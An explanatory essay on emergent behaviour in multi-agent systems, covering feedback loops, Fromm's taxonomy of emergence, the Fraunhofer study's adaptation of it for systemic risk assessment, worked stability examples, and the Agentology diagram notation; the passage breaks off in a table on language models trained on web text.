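# Characterising emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems by their agents, components and interactions

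## Agents, components, interactions and emergence

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Examples include road traffic, stock exchanges, ant colonies and groups of AI programs that divide a piece of work among themselves. Such systems often behave in ways that none of their members does. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards. Researchers call this behaviour emergent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the philosophical use of the term to Lewes in 1875. Companies are now connecting AI agents to markets, networks and each other. The people who assess the risks can usually examine an agent more easily than the system it will join, so they want to know how far they can predict the system's behaviour from a description of its agents and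 how they are connected.

### The parts and how they affect one another

Suppose an online shop sells one model of espresso machine, and ten thousand people have each given a program a budget and told it to buy one at a good moment. Every hour the shop sets a new price based on the previous hour's sales. The programs exchange no messages and observe only the price. Because the price depends on sales, it gives each program indirect information about what the others bought.

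Each of these programs is an agent, meaning a part of a system that observes, decides and acts towards a goal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, counts everything from a heating controller to a self-driving car as an agent. It also counts people and organisations, so the shoppers and the shop are agents too. The programs might be short scripts or language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) with instructions, a memory and usually some tools, such as access to a payment account.

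A component is any part, other than an agent, that the behaviour depends on. Some components sit between agents, like the price feed and the shop's stock database. Others sit inside an agent, like its language model or its instructions. Much of the literature counts agents as components too. The distinction is useful because a component can link the behaviour of several agents even when none of them acts on another. If all ten thousand programs run on the same language model, they may well misread the same price in the same way in the same hour.

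Agents interact directly when they send messages or observe each other, and indirectly when one changes the shared environment and another reacts to the change. Ants interact indirectly through scent trails, and the buying programs do so through the price. If the programs announced their plans on a forum, their interaction would be direct. The interaction structure of a system is the pattern of which agents and components affect which others, directly or indirectly.

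One program buying one machine at two o'clock is an event on the micro level, the level of the parts and their local actions. How the price moves over a week belongs to the macro level, the behaviour of the system as a whole. The boundary between the two levels depends on what one wants to explain. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau gives the example of a living cell, which is a whole relative to its molecules but a part relative to the organism.

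Emergent behaviour is macro-level behaviour that arises from interaction and that no part shows alone. The definition requires interaction because nearly every whole has some property that its parts lack. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) gives file cabinets and decks of cards as examples in *Varieties of Emergence*. Bedau calls having such a property nominal emergence. A circle has it, since no single point on the circle has a shape.

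### Feedback and its two signs

Feedback occurs when a change in a quantity sets off a chain of effects that leads back to the same quantity. Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems* gives the example of a savings account, where the balance determines the interest and the interest raises the balance. This is positive, or reinforcing, feedback, which amplifies a change in either direction. Negative, or balancing, feedback opposes the change, as when a hot cup of coffee cools towards room temperature. The terms do not indicate whether the feedback is desirable, so wages and prices that push each other up are also an example of positive feedback.

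In the espresso shop the loop runs from price to purchases and back to price. Let the shop add one dollar to its usual price for every ten sales above the usual hourly number, and take one dollar off for every ten below. Write *x* for the gap in dollars between the current price and the usual one, and *b* for the number of extra purchases that the agents together make in an hour for each dollar of that gap. If they hold back when the price is high, *b* is negative. Then

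*x*(next hour) = (*b*/10) · *x*(this hour), and after *t* hours *x* = (*b*/10)^*t* · *x*(start).

Now let a chance burst of sales push the price up by one dollar.

| Agents' response to each extra dollar (*b*) | Feedback | Price gap in successive hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fewer purchases | negative | +1.00, −0.50, +0.25, −0.13 | fades |
| 15 fewer purchases | negative | +1.00, −1.50, +2.25, −3.38 | widening swings |
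| 5 more purchases | positive | +1.00, +0.50, +0.25, +0.13 | fades |
| 15 more purchases | positive | +1.00, +1.50, +2.25, +3.38 | runaway price |

Agents may buy more as the price climbs because they reasonably think the machines are selling out. If each extra dollar leads to 15 more purchases, the price is about 58 dollars above normal after ten hours and keeps climbing until budgets or stock run out. The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback as well as its sign. A mild rush to buy dies away, while a strong tendency to hold back produces growing swings, because the agents are correcting for a price that already reflects last hour's correction. *Thinking in Systems* lists late information among the reasons balancing feedback can fail. Darius and colleagues likewise hold that feedback alone does not guarantee an emergent phenomenon.

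The feedback in all four rows is top-down because the loop passes through the price, which is a state of the whole system. If one agent's purchase prompted a neighbour to buy, and that purchase prompted the next neighbour, the feedback would be peer-to-peer, passing between parts on the same level. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* classifies emergence largely by this difference.

### Hard to foresee, or impossible to deduce

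Behaviour that no part shows alone can still be easy to predict. As long as budgets and stock last, the formula gives the espresso price at hour 50 without working through the previous 49 hours. Bedau calls a property that can be derived this easily from the parts "resultant". His earlier paper, *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997), sets a stricter test. A macro-level state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. If each buying program had its own price ceiling, memory of past prices and timetable, the short formula would probably no longer work, and finding the price at hour 50 would require simulating every hour up to that point.

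Bedau's standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Under this rule the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows and changes for 1,103 steps before settling into a stable state. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the game. No general shortcut exists, because one can build a universal computer inside the game. No procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will halt, so no procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will settle down.

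Chalmers defines weak emergence differently from Bedau, as behaviour that is *unexpected* given the principles that govern the parts. Fromm treats the two definitions as equivalent, but the difference matters to a risk assessor. If the runaway price surprised the shop's staff, it was weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition, even though a competent analyst could have written down the formula beforehand. By Bedau's definition it was not, regardless of who was surprised, because the formula made simulation unnecessary. He argues that even a superhumanly fast calculator would have to simulate a weakly emergent state. Better analysis can therefore remove surprise but not the need for simulation, though it can reveal that need. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, considers Bedau's condition too broad on its own and adds that the macro-level states must be compressible, meaning that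 they can be described more briefly than by listing them all. That seems right, since otherwise patternless noise might count as weakly emergent.

Chalmers defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, *even in principle*, from truths about the lower level. He believes there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red, so nature must contain further basic laws that connect brain states to experience. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" because it requires wholes with causal powers that do not come from their parts. He also complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers from decades earlier. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, defends both weak and strong emergence as coherent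 and argues for a strongly emergent free will.

The dispute over strong emergence matters little for markets and software. Chalmers himself thinks that an ideal reasoner with all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts of economics, and Darius and colleagues know of no multi-agent system that produces strong emergence. When agents' joint behaviour surprises people, it is sensible to presume that the parts and their interactions explain it, even if the explanation takes a lot of work to find.

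### Safe agents, unsafe system

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Darius and colleagues extend it to any system that combines people and technology. They define it as the risk of an event that significantly impairs such a system or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. The damage can be sudden, as in a blackout, or slow, as in the growing polarisation that they attribute to interactions between social media, ranking algorithms and public opinion.

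A system can be unsafe even when each of its agents is safe. Suppose a careful developer tests all 10,000 buying programs on a list of prices, and each one stays within budget, buys one machine and pays the right account. Because the list is fixed in advance, a program's purchase cannot change the next price, so the tests leave out the feedback loop that causes the trouble. The rule "buy sooner if the price is climbing" is sound for one shopper but ruinous when enough shoppers follow it at once.

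The general reason, according to Bedau, is that when a part's behaviour depends on the state of its neighbours, knowing how it behaves in isolation is not enough to understand how it will behave in every setting. Darius and colleagues similarly say that good effects at the micro level need not add up to a good effect at the macro level, and that the same is true of bad effects. They do not test this claim, and an invented shop example shows only that it can happen. We would need evidence from real agents to know how often it does.

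A feedback loop that makes espresso machines expensive is not a systemic risk. The same loop in the market for heating fuel in January might be, because people cannot put off buying fuel and some would go cold. The two markets have the same interaction structure but differ in how much people depend on the product.

### Whether similar structures behave alike

Assessors would rather recognise a structure that has caused trouble elsewhere than wait for each new system to fail. Darius and colleagues base their method on the assumption that combinations of people and technology with similar structures will have similar emergent effects and risks, and they have devised a diagram notation for recording those structures. The idea is older than AI agents. In a passage reproduced in the reading notes *producing health* (2024), Meadows called it a central insight of systems theory that systems with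 similar feedback structures produce similar dynamic behaviour, however different they look from outside.

The Fraunhofer study gives grounds for caution, because it also describes risks as dependent on their domain. Its example is a coordinated virus attack on several kinds of network. An attack on the power grid can cause a blackout, but the gas network would still have gas in its pipes, and virus scanners and backups would prevent a complete failure of the internet. One could fairly reply that the pipes and backups are themselves components, so the three structures were never the same. But that makes similarity much harder to establish from a sketch of who is connected to whom.

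Weak emergence need not prevent us from predicting the *kind* of behaviour a system will show, because this does not require predicting its exact course. Bedau compares the Game of Life with two close variants. In the first, living cells survive only with exactly three living neighbours, and every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few static or blinking remnants. In the second, birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours, and a chaotic mixture of living and dead cells spreads across the grid from almost any start. Only simulation yields the exact pattern in each variant, but anyone who has watched a few runs can easily forecast the general outcome. The variants are a problem for the structural assumption, because they have the same grid and neighbours, yet a small change in the rule that each cell follows turns collapse into unlimited growth.

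Biologists have had the same argument over gene networks. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, modelled a common pattern called the bi-fan, in which two genes each regulate the same two others. They simulated five variants and found no behaviour characteristic of the pattern. Two of the variants had only promoting connections, so even a diagram that marked each connection as promoting or inhibiting would show them as identical. Yet one switched on a target gene only when both inputs were present, and the other when either was. This evidence comes from a model of genes, which do not pursue goals, but agents that can learn and follow instructions seem likely to allow more variation than genes do.

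By contrast, Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, examined all 104 distinct patterns of three connected genes, treating each gene as either on or off. They accept that a network's structure does not strongly determine which patterns of gene activity it produces, but argue that structure does determine broader properties, such as how complex the network's dynamics are and how varied the cycles it can settle into are. Networks with similar structures might therefore share a range of possible behaviours and still behave differently.

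Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on what "structure" includes. The four rows of the espresso table have the same agents, price feed and connections, but they produce two quiet markets, one runaway market and one with growing swings. If structure means only the connections, the assumption already fails in this example. If it also includes the sign and strength of each response, the assumption holds, but the assessor then needs the value of *b*, which has to come from studying how the agents react to a moving price.

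## Fromm's classification of emergence by feedback

In the espresso market, the same connections produced steady prices, runaway prices or growing swings, depending on how the agents responded. Fromm, a computer scientist, published a classification in 2005 that accounts for such responses by sorting emergence in multi-agent systems into four types according to the feedback that produces it. Darius and colleagues treat it as the standard taxonomy and use it to decide which structures to examine for systemic risk. They also change it, and some of their changes reverse whether a system is classed as stable.

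### Why feedback

Fromm doubts that a formal definition of emergence could cover every case, because each case brings new entities that follow their own laws. He thinks a good classification is the next best thing. In his view, emergence puzzles people when they see an effect but not its cause, as with a traffic jam on a road that has no obstacle. Explaining it means finding the hidden cause, so he groups cases by the kind of cause and effect involved. The cause is harder to find when the whole influences its parts, because causes then run both up and down between the levels.

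Others had classified systems in similar ways. David Eppstein classified cellular automata, which are grid worlds like the Game of Life, by whether their patterns can grow, shrink or do both. Stephen Jones divided emergence into three orders: systems without feedback, with feedback and with "mutualistic" feedback. Fromm found Jones's third order unclear and objected that the classification left out strong emergence.

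Fromm also claims that sorting by how predictable the behaviour is, or by how fixed the roles of the parts are, would give the same types. He assigns predictability and roles to whole types, so the subtypes of each type share them.

| Type | Feedback | Boundary where it arises | Roles of the parts | Predictability | Fromm's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia, simple intentional | none, only fixed commands or constraints | agent and system, one direction | fixed | predictable | clocks, steam engines, the function of a program |
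| Ib, simple unintentional | peer-to-peer | agent and agent | fixed | predictable | gas pressure, the slope of a sandpile, avalanches |
| IIa, weak, stable | top-down, negative | agent and group or system, both directions | flexible | in principle, but not in every detail | foraging ants, flocks, Wikipedia, prices under supply and demand |
| IIb, weak, unstable | top-down, positive | agent and group or system, both directions | flexible | in principle, but not in every detail | market bubbles, fads, slums, the victory of VHS |
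| IIIa, multiple | top-down, positive and negative | agent and group or system, both directions | fluctuating | chaotic or not predictable | zebra stripes, real stock markets, the Game of Life |
| IIIb, adaptive | many feedbacks | large barriers to further evolution | fluctuating, with new roles appearing | chaotic or not predictable | new species after mass extinctions, scientific revolutions |
| IV, strong | all of the above, and feedback between systems | one evolutionary system and another | a whole new world of roles | not even in principle | life, culture |

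### From clocks to cultures

A clock is an example of Fromm's Type Ia emergence. Its maker gives each gear a fixed role, and together the gears show the time, which no gear does alone. Fromm criticises such systems as brittle, because one broken part can stop the whole system if there is no spare. He sees the same weakness in planned economies.

Type Ib covers crowds of similar, loosely connected elements. Fromm counts a statistical quantity as emergent only if it makes no sense for one element. The slope of a sandpile qualifies because a single grain of sand has no slope. An average salary does not, because each person has a salary. Although Fromm introduces Type I as having no feedback, he allows peer-to-peer feedback in Type Ib, where one excited particle excites the next. The result is a wave, a chain reaction or a cascade, as in a row of dominoes.

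In Type II emergence, the whole acts back on its parts. A bird in a flock keeps its distance from its nearest neighbours but steers towards the centre of the flock, so its path depends on a shape that all the birds make together. Fromm places flocks in Type IIa, along with competitive markets, where a high price reduces demand and increases supply until the price falls. He thinks such systems need variety among their parts as well as a common constraint, and he doubts that Wikipedia would work if all its contributors were clones. Ten thousand buying programs that run on one language model come close to being clones, although Fromm's remark was not about AI.

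Type IIb mostly involves imitation. People assume a popular product is good and buy it, which makes it more popular. News editors see a story everywhere and conclude that it is important. Fromm calls these systems unstable, but the term describes only how they move away from their starting point. A fad soon collapses, while the VHS videotape and the QWERTY keyboard, which he also lists here, won their markets through the same kind of feedback loop and kept them for a long time. An assessor therefore cannot predict from the Type IIb label alone whether a market will crash or become a monopoly.

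Real stock markets combine positive and negative feedback, which puts them in Type IIIa. When a share rises, imitators buy it and push it higher, until the high price deters buyers. Fromm's other cases have positive feedback at short range and negative feedback at long range. In a zebra's coat, one chemical boosts its own production and that of an inhibitor, which spreads faster, so a patch of colour grows only to a certain width. He also finds this pattern among agents, in a game that Martin Nowak and Robert May studied in 1992. Players on a grid either always cooperate or always cheat, and after each round every square goes to the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Clusters of cooperators grow because their members support one another, until there is so much for cheaters to exploit that cheating spreads and the clusters shrink.

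Type IIIb requires a barrier that holds a system in its current state, and often a shock that breaks it. A mass extinction, for example, opens up roles that earlier species had filled. Fromm describes scientific revolutions in the same way, with an old theory as the barrier. Darius and colleagues add the example of computers replacing typewriters. They suggest that conventions arising among language-model agents might also be Type IIIb, although they cannot say what the barrier or the shock would be.

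Fromm rejects any suggestion that Type IV emergence involves magic, and bases his argument on the number of possible proteins. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of *n* amino acids has 20^*n* possible sequences. He compares this with 10^120, a rough estimate of the number of bits that all the matter in the universe has processed. A chain of 93 amino acids has more possible sequences than that. He concludes that no calculation could work through the possibilities, and that the laws of atoms do not determine the forms of life in any usable sense. But this is a limit on computing power, which would not stop Chalmers's ideal reasoner. Fromm's strong emergence is therefore a weaker notion than Chalmers's, though both use the phrase "in principle".

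The claim that feedback and predictability give the same types is also doubtful. The espresso price feeds back on every buyer, which makes the market Type II, yet a one-line formula gives its whole future. Fromm also notes that systems with delayed feedback can behave chaotically, so a system with a single delayed loop could be Type II by its feedback and Type III by its predictability.

### Sign, strength and delay

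Fromm's rule for Type II emergence is that negative feedback produces stable behaviour and positive feedback produces unstable behaviour. His detailed discussion labels the negative subtype IIa and the positive one IIb, although an early sentence reverses them as "(a) positive or (b) negative". A small calculation shows where the stability rule fails.

Many agents share a server, and *x* is the number of requests per second above the usual level. All the agents see *x*, and between one reading and the next they change their requests by *g* times *x* in total. Then

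*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *g* · *x*(*t*) = (1 + *g*) · *x*(*t*), and so *x*(*t*) = (1 + *g*)^*t* · *x*(0).

Start with 100 requests too many.

| *g* | Sign | First readings | Tenth reading after the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | positive | 100, 110, 121, 133 | 259 | steady growth |
| −0.5 | negative | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | 0.1 | fades |
| −2.5 | negative | 100, −150, 225, −337.5 | 5,767 | widening swings |

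With *g* = −2.5 the agents withdraw 250 requests in response to an excess of 100, overcorrecting like the espresso buyers who held back too strongly. The deviation then grows much faster than under the positive feedback in the first row. On a real server the swings would stop growing when the load reached zero or the machine's capacity. A deviation shrinks only if 1 + *g* lies between −1 and 1, so *g* must lie between −2 and 0. When *g* is between −2 and −1, the load overshoots each time, but by less and less.

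The sign of the feedback depends on what would happen without it. The server's excess halves at each step (100, 50, 25), as did the espresso price gap when each extra dollar led to five more purchases, but the feedback is negative for the server and was positive in the shop. If nobody responded, the server's excess would stay at 100, so a response that removes half of it is opposing. The price gap would have vanished within an hour, so a response that preserved half of it was reinforcing. Someone who labels a loop from observed values without knowing the rule behind them could get the sign wrong.

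Delay can turn a safe response into a dangerous one. Suppose the agents still use *g* = −0.5, but the load figure they see is three readings old:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − 0.5 · *x*(*t*−3).

If the excess has been 100 for some time, it falls to −125 by the fifth reading, climbs to 150 by the twelfth and drops to about −178 by the nineteenth. The agents keep withdrawing requests after the excess has gone because they are reacting to old figures. The swings would die away if the delay were only one or two readings.

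Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, study this problem in networks of autonomous agents with no one in charge. They describe how delayed status information makes resource use oscillate inefficiently, even though each agent decides reasonably given the information it has. Their remedy is to give some agents selected misinformation, which plausibly helps because agents that see different figures are less likely to rush to the same resource at once.

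### Whose states an agent responds to

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, drop the link between sign and stability. In their version of Type II the feedback may be positive or negative, and the behaviour may be stable or unstable in either case, which fits the arithmetic. They also turn the first two types into formulas. They write *p*ᵢ for the observable state of agent *i*, such as its position, *u*ᵢ for its action and *P* for the states of all the agents together. The rate at which an agent's state changes is then

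Type I: d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ, *t*)

Type II: d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ(*P*, *u*ᵢ, *t*).

In Type I, how an agent changes depends on its own state and on instructions or forces from outside. In Type II, it also depends on the states of other agents. Six objects drifting round in a circular current are an example of Type I. For Type II, Vega and Nowzari describe robots that can sense only whether another robot is in view. Each robot turns one way if it sees another and the opposite way if it does not, and under the right conditions the group ends up moving in a circle. The two circles can look identical, so an observer needs to know the mechanism to tell which type it is.

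These formulas are easier to apply than Fromm's wording, because one can often list an agent's inputs by reading its code, but they classify some systems differently. A domino falls when its neighbour hits it, so its change depends on the state of another part. This makes a row of dominoes Type II for Vega and Nowzari but Type Ib for Fromm. Because *P* contains every agent's state, the formula does not separate a response to one neighbour from a response to the state of the whole. Vega and Nowzari's Type I formula leaves out interaction. If emergent behaviour has to arise from interaction, as most definitions require, objects drifting in a current do not show any. A clock, their own example of nominal emergence, also fits this formula badly, since each gear turns because the next one does.

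They also disagree with Fromm about the higher types. They number strong emergence as Type III and regard his multiple emergence as several ordinary kinds of emergence acting in one system, which is probably a fair description of a stock market.

### Other ways to sort emergence

Bedau distinguishes nominal, weak and strong emergence by how the behaviour of the whole relates to the facts about the parts, regardless of feedback. Fromm uses the names "nominal" and "weak" for his Types I and II, but his categories do not match Bedau's. For example, a flock's shape is a property that no single bird has, so the flock is nominally emergent in Bedau's sense, whether or not it is also weakly or strongly emergent, but Fromm places it only in Type II.

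The Game of Life is a bigger problem for Fromm's scheme. It is Bedau's standard example of weak emergence, which Fromm identifies with Type II, yet Fromm puts its patterns in Type IIIa because they expand and contract under both signs of feedback. He also attributes the difficulty of deriving weakly emergent behaviour to top-down feedback, but a cell responds to its eight neighbours and never to the grid as a whole. Treating the neighbours as a small group, and their number as a property of that group, would make "top-down" so broad that it might also cover a falling domino. It seems more likely that peer-to-peer interaction alone can make simulation necessary, in which case Type Ib is not always as predictable as Fromm's scheme implies.

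Bar-Yam (2004) first separates the emergence of behaviour from the historical emergence of a new kind of system. He then sorts behaviour by what an observer would have to examine to find it. In Fromm's summary, Bar-Yam's Type 0 concerns the parts in isolation, and Type 1, which is weak emergence, concerns the parts with their positions in the whole. Type 2 concerns a constraint on the whole collection, and Type 3 concerns a relation between the system and its environment. Bar-Yam calls Types 2 and 3 strong emergence.

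Suppose a hidden rule allows only an even number of three light switches to be on. Someone who watches any two switches will see every combination, because the rule shows only in all three together. Bar-Yam calls this kind of constraint on a whole collection strong emergence, though there is nothing mysterious about a rule that anyone can write down. Fromm calls this use of the word "a bit idiosyncratic". The example matters to risk assessors because tests on pairs of agents can miss a pattern that only the full group shows.

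In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul warned that unwanted emergent behaviour would increase as software grew more complex, connected and geographically spread out. He proposed one taxonomy for the misbehaviour and another for its typical causes. The misbehaviours include livelock and thrashing, where a computer spends its time moving data between memory and disk instead of doing useful work. The causes include massive scale, decentralised control, misconfiguration and unexpected loads. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, notes that Mogul's examples mostly concern lost performance and fairness in operating systems and networks.

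Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of Brown University student reviews of the paper, asks how emergent misbehaviour differs from an ordinary bug. He argues that ants act without seeing the colony, but a software architect usually sees the whole system, so a failure to predict its behaviour is just a design error. This objection applies well to a program that one company wrote, but much less to a market where agents from many owners meet, because nobody designed the whole. Rushby suspects that such failures are usually just unexpected, but thinks it may still be useful to treat them as a separate kind when the system is complicated enough.

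One symptom can have several causes, so a list of symptoms cannot replace a classification by cause. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which robots fail to make progress. In a deadlock, every robot is blocked. In a livelock, the robots keep reacting to one another without making progress. In an oscillation, a pattern recurs, as when the fix for one deadlock creates another whose fix restores the first. Two robots that keep sidestepping into each other's path repeat themselves because of peer-to-peer feedback, which would be Type Ib in Fromm's scheme. The agents on the shared server repeat themselves because they all overreact to its load, which would be Type IIa. A share price may do so because imitators and bargain hunters take turns, which would be Type IIIa, and each of these types calls for a different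 repair.

The same cause can also produce different symptoms. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes distributed computer systems that get stuck in a degraded state because of feedback loops between their components, even though each component works correctly. For example, programs that resend requests to a slow server can keep it overloaded long after the original rush has passed. This is positive feedback, as in a fad, but it produces a lasting bad state instead of a brief boom. According to the paper, such failures arise when people combine systems that each return to a good state on their own. An assessor could therefore correctly classify two components as stable and still miss the failure they produce together.

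### How the Fraunhofer study changes the types

Darius and colleagues accept that nobody can predict the effect itself from the interaction structure, but hold that Fromm's types indicate which form of effect to expect. They treat type IIa as a guarantee of stable behaviour and type IIb as a potential source of systemic risk, so the boundary between these two types is the most important one for assessors.

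The Fraunhofer version draws the boundary between stable type IIa and unstable type IIb differently from Fromm. In the Fraunhofer version, IIa usually needs positive and negative feedback that balance each other, while IIb has only one of the two, whichever it is. Fromm reserves the combination of both for IIIa. Under the Fraunhofer rule, a room thermostat would be unstable, because it works by negative feedback alone. The rule is more plausible for a crowd of imitators, which may well be stable if enough cautious buyers hold it in check.

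| Response | By Fromm's rule | By the rule of Darius and colleagues | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.1 | IIb, unstable | IIb, unstable | steady growth |
| *g* = −0.5 | IIa, stable | IIb, unstable | fades |
| *g* = −2.5 | IIa, stable | IIb, unstable | widening swings |

Fromm's rule wrongly classes the overreacting agents as stable, and the Fraunhofer rule wrongly classes the moderate ones as unstable. Both rules base stability on the sign of the feedback, which is not enough to determine it. Assessors can still use Fromm's labels for the sign, as long as they judge stability separately, using the strength and delay of the response.

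The change also makes IIa and IIIa harder to tell apart, since both now combine positive and negative feedback. They still differ in timing, because the study describes IIIa as short-term positive feedback with long-term negative feedback. Its example of IIIa is an echo chamber, where a group's excited discussion of a false claim raises the claim's ranking and confirms the group's belief. According to the study, however, this is only the IIb part of a IIIa system unless there is a correction from outside.

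Its example of IIb is nuclear chain reactions, but Fromm mentions chain reactions under Ib. Both descriptions fit the physics. More fission increases the flow of neutrons, which is a property of the whole, and a greater flow causes more fission. But a nucleus splits when one neutron hits it, however many others are in flight, so Fromm's placement seems better. He is not entirely consistent, though, because he also lists cascades under IIb, where people copy what they see most others doing.

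The distinction affects how a regulator might intervene. If a bank fails because one borrower did not repay it, the failure is part of a peer-to-peer cascade, and guaranteeing that loan might stop the cascade. A trader who sells because the market has fallen is responding to a price that everyone sees, so cutting one connection would change little. The regulator would have to slow or halt trading across the whole market.

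Darius and colleagues describe Type Ib as emergence among passive components, such as water molecules in a wave, and conclude that it cannot occur among interacting agents. Fromm partly supports this, since he characterises Type I systems as closed and made of passive entities. But he also defines Type Ib by peer-to-peer feedback at the boundary between agents, and this definition does not require the agents to be passive. Among active agents, for example, one bank's default can cause others, and a language-model agent can pass a false statement to the next agent, which builds on it. The study's list of risks includes "strong coupling", where agents trust one another and copy harmful actions. An assessor who followed the study's advice to disregard Type I could easily overlook that risk.

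## Drawing a system to find its feedback loops

Before assessors can classify a system by its feedback, they have to find the loops. Loops are easy to miss in a written description, because it covers one step at a time and the step that closes a loop may belong to a different company. Darius and colleagues therefore developed Agentology, a notation for drawing all the steps together. Its structure diagrams show which agents affect which others, and its process diagrams show what happens in what order and where it feeds back.

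### From boxology to Agentology

Agentology descends from a notation for the inside of a single AI system. Some AI programs reason with explicit symbols and rules, while others learn patterns from data. By 2019 so many papers combined the two approaches, in so many vocabularies, that van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, proposed a common way to draw them. Ovals stand for algorithms, labelled "KR" (knowledge representation) if they reason and "ML" (machine learning) if they learn. Boxes stand for what goes in and comes out, labelled "sym" for symbols and "data" for things like images or numbers. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, becomes

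data → ML → sym → KR → sym

because a learning component evaluates positions and a conventional search then uses the results. The two researchers checked their patterns against more than 50 papers and claim that every system they found fits one of them.

Such drawings can bring out similarities that jargon hides. Inductive logic programming, probabilistic soft logic and Markov logic networks use quite different mathematics, but all three fit the pattern sym → ML → sym. Darius and colleagues hope to find similarities between risky systems in the same way. But van Harmelen and ten Teije claim only that the three methods have the same goal, not that they behave or fail alike. Boxology's success at sorting papers is therefore little evidence that systems with similar structures carry similar risks.

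Later versions could also represent people and multiple agents. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) added hexagons for models and triangles for "actors", meaning people, software agents or robots, but left interaction between actors for future work. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Actors* (Meyer-Vitali and Mulder, 2021) extended the notation to distributed systems whose actors interact. *Visualization of Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning with Human Involvement* (Witschel, Pande and colleagues, 2021) described the roles that people typically play in hybrid systems. Darius and colleagues cite the original boxology and the version by Witschel and colleagues as their inspiration. Researchers still use boxology itself, for instance in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), which compares thirteen ways of coupling language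 models with rules.

### What the symbols mean

Agentology has symbols for three kinds of agent. A deterministic agent, such as a heating controller, always responds to the same situation in the same way. A probabilistic agent, such as a language model, may respond differently each time. The third kind is a human or a group of humans, who may act rationally or irrationally. The white background of the diagram represents the environment.

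Four styles of line show how agents affect one another.

| Line | Meaning | Example from the espresso market |
|---|---|---|
| Information or delegation | one agent informs another or hands it a task | a shopper gives a program a budget |
| Communication or assignment | two agents exchange messages, or one sets a task and expects a reaction | a program places an order and the shop confirms it |
| Coordination | an agent changes the environment or a technical subsystem, and others react | purchases move the price that every program sees |
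| Repetition | information or delegation passes along a chain of similar agents | a rumour travels from program to program |

Unlike coordination, communication requires an intention to inform. The study's examples of coordination are traffic lights and animal tracks, which prompt a predator to give chase even though the animal left them unintentionally. Other symbols mark the trigger that starts a system, the effects it produces, and subsystems such as a group of agents with the same function. Analysts can attach a written description to any symbol.

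In a process diagram, each rounded box is a stage. Solid arrows lead from one stage to the next, and dashed arrows show feedback from a later stage to an earlier one. Analysts can mark this feedback as positive or negative. Micro-level stages go at the bottom, and the behaviour they jointly produce goes above them. For the espresso market, the bottom row would read "programs see the price", "programs buy" and "shop counts sales". An upward arrow would lead from these to "price surge", and a dashed arrow would run back down to "programs see the price", showing the top-down feedback on which Fromm's types depend.

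The notation has no symbol for the strength of a response or for delay, although either can determine whether a loop settles down. It also has no symbol for a component that is not an agent, such as a language model that drives ten thousand buying programs. Unless the analyst added a note about the shared model, the drawing would look the same as if each program used a different model, and would not show the risk of shared mistakes.

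### Four steps

Darius and colleagues explain their symbols but do not say what order to work in. The order below suits their notation and makes up for some of its gaps.

1. **List the agents and components.** Include people and organisations, as well as anything that several agents share, such as a model, a database or a price feed.
2. **Draw the influences.** For each agent, ask what it observes and what its actions change, including in the shared environment.
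3. **Find the feedback.** Follow the lines from each agent until they return to it or run out. Record the sign and delay of every loop, and its strength if anyone has measured it.
4. **Assign a type and state the expected effect.** Say which quantity will change, in which direction and over what period, so that later events can prove the forecast wrong.

The sign of a feedback loop depends on how many of its links reverse the direction of a change. The feedback is negative if that number is odd and positive if it is even or zero, because each pair of reversals cancels out. For example, when espresso buyers hold back at high prices, a higher price leads to fewer purchases, which is a reversal. More purchases lead to a higher price, which is not a reversal. The loop therefore has one reversal, and its feedback is negative.

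The second step usually takes the most work, because the link that closes a loop often runs through something nobody thinks of as a connection. A developer who looks for other programs that exchange messages with a buying program will find none. To find the loop, the developer has to ask what a purchase changes and who else observes that change.

### Language models that learn from the web

The study illustrates types IIa and IIb with two examples about training data. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where people also publish text that models wrote. New models therefore learn partly from the output of older ones, including "hallucinations", which are statements a model made up. In the first example, people correct the hallucinations before they reach the next model. In the second, crawlers, programs that automatically download web pages, collect everything unchecked.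 The four steps give the following result.

| | Human correction | Uncurated crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | language models, developers, people who publish generated text, people who correct it | language models, developers, people who publish generated text, crawlers |
| Components | the web, the training set | the web, the training set |
| Interactions | mostly indirect, through web text | mostly indirect, through web text |
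| Feedback | positive, as models learn and repeat errors; negative, as people remove them | positive only |
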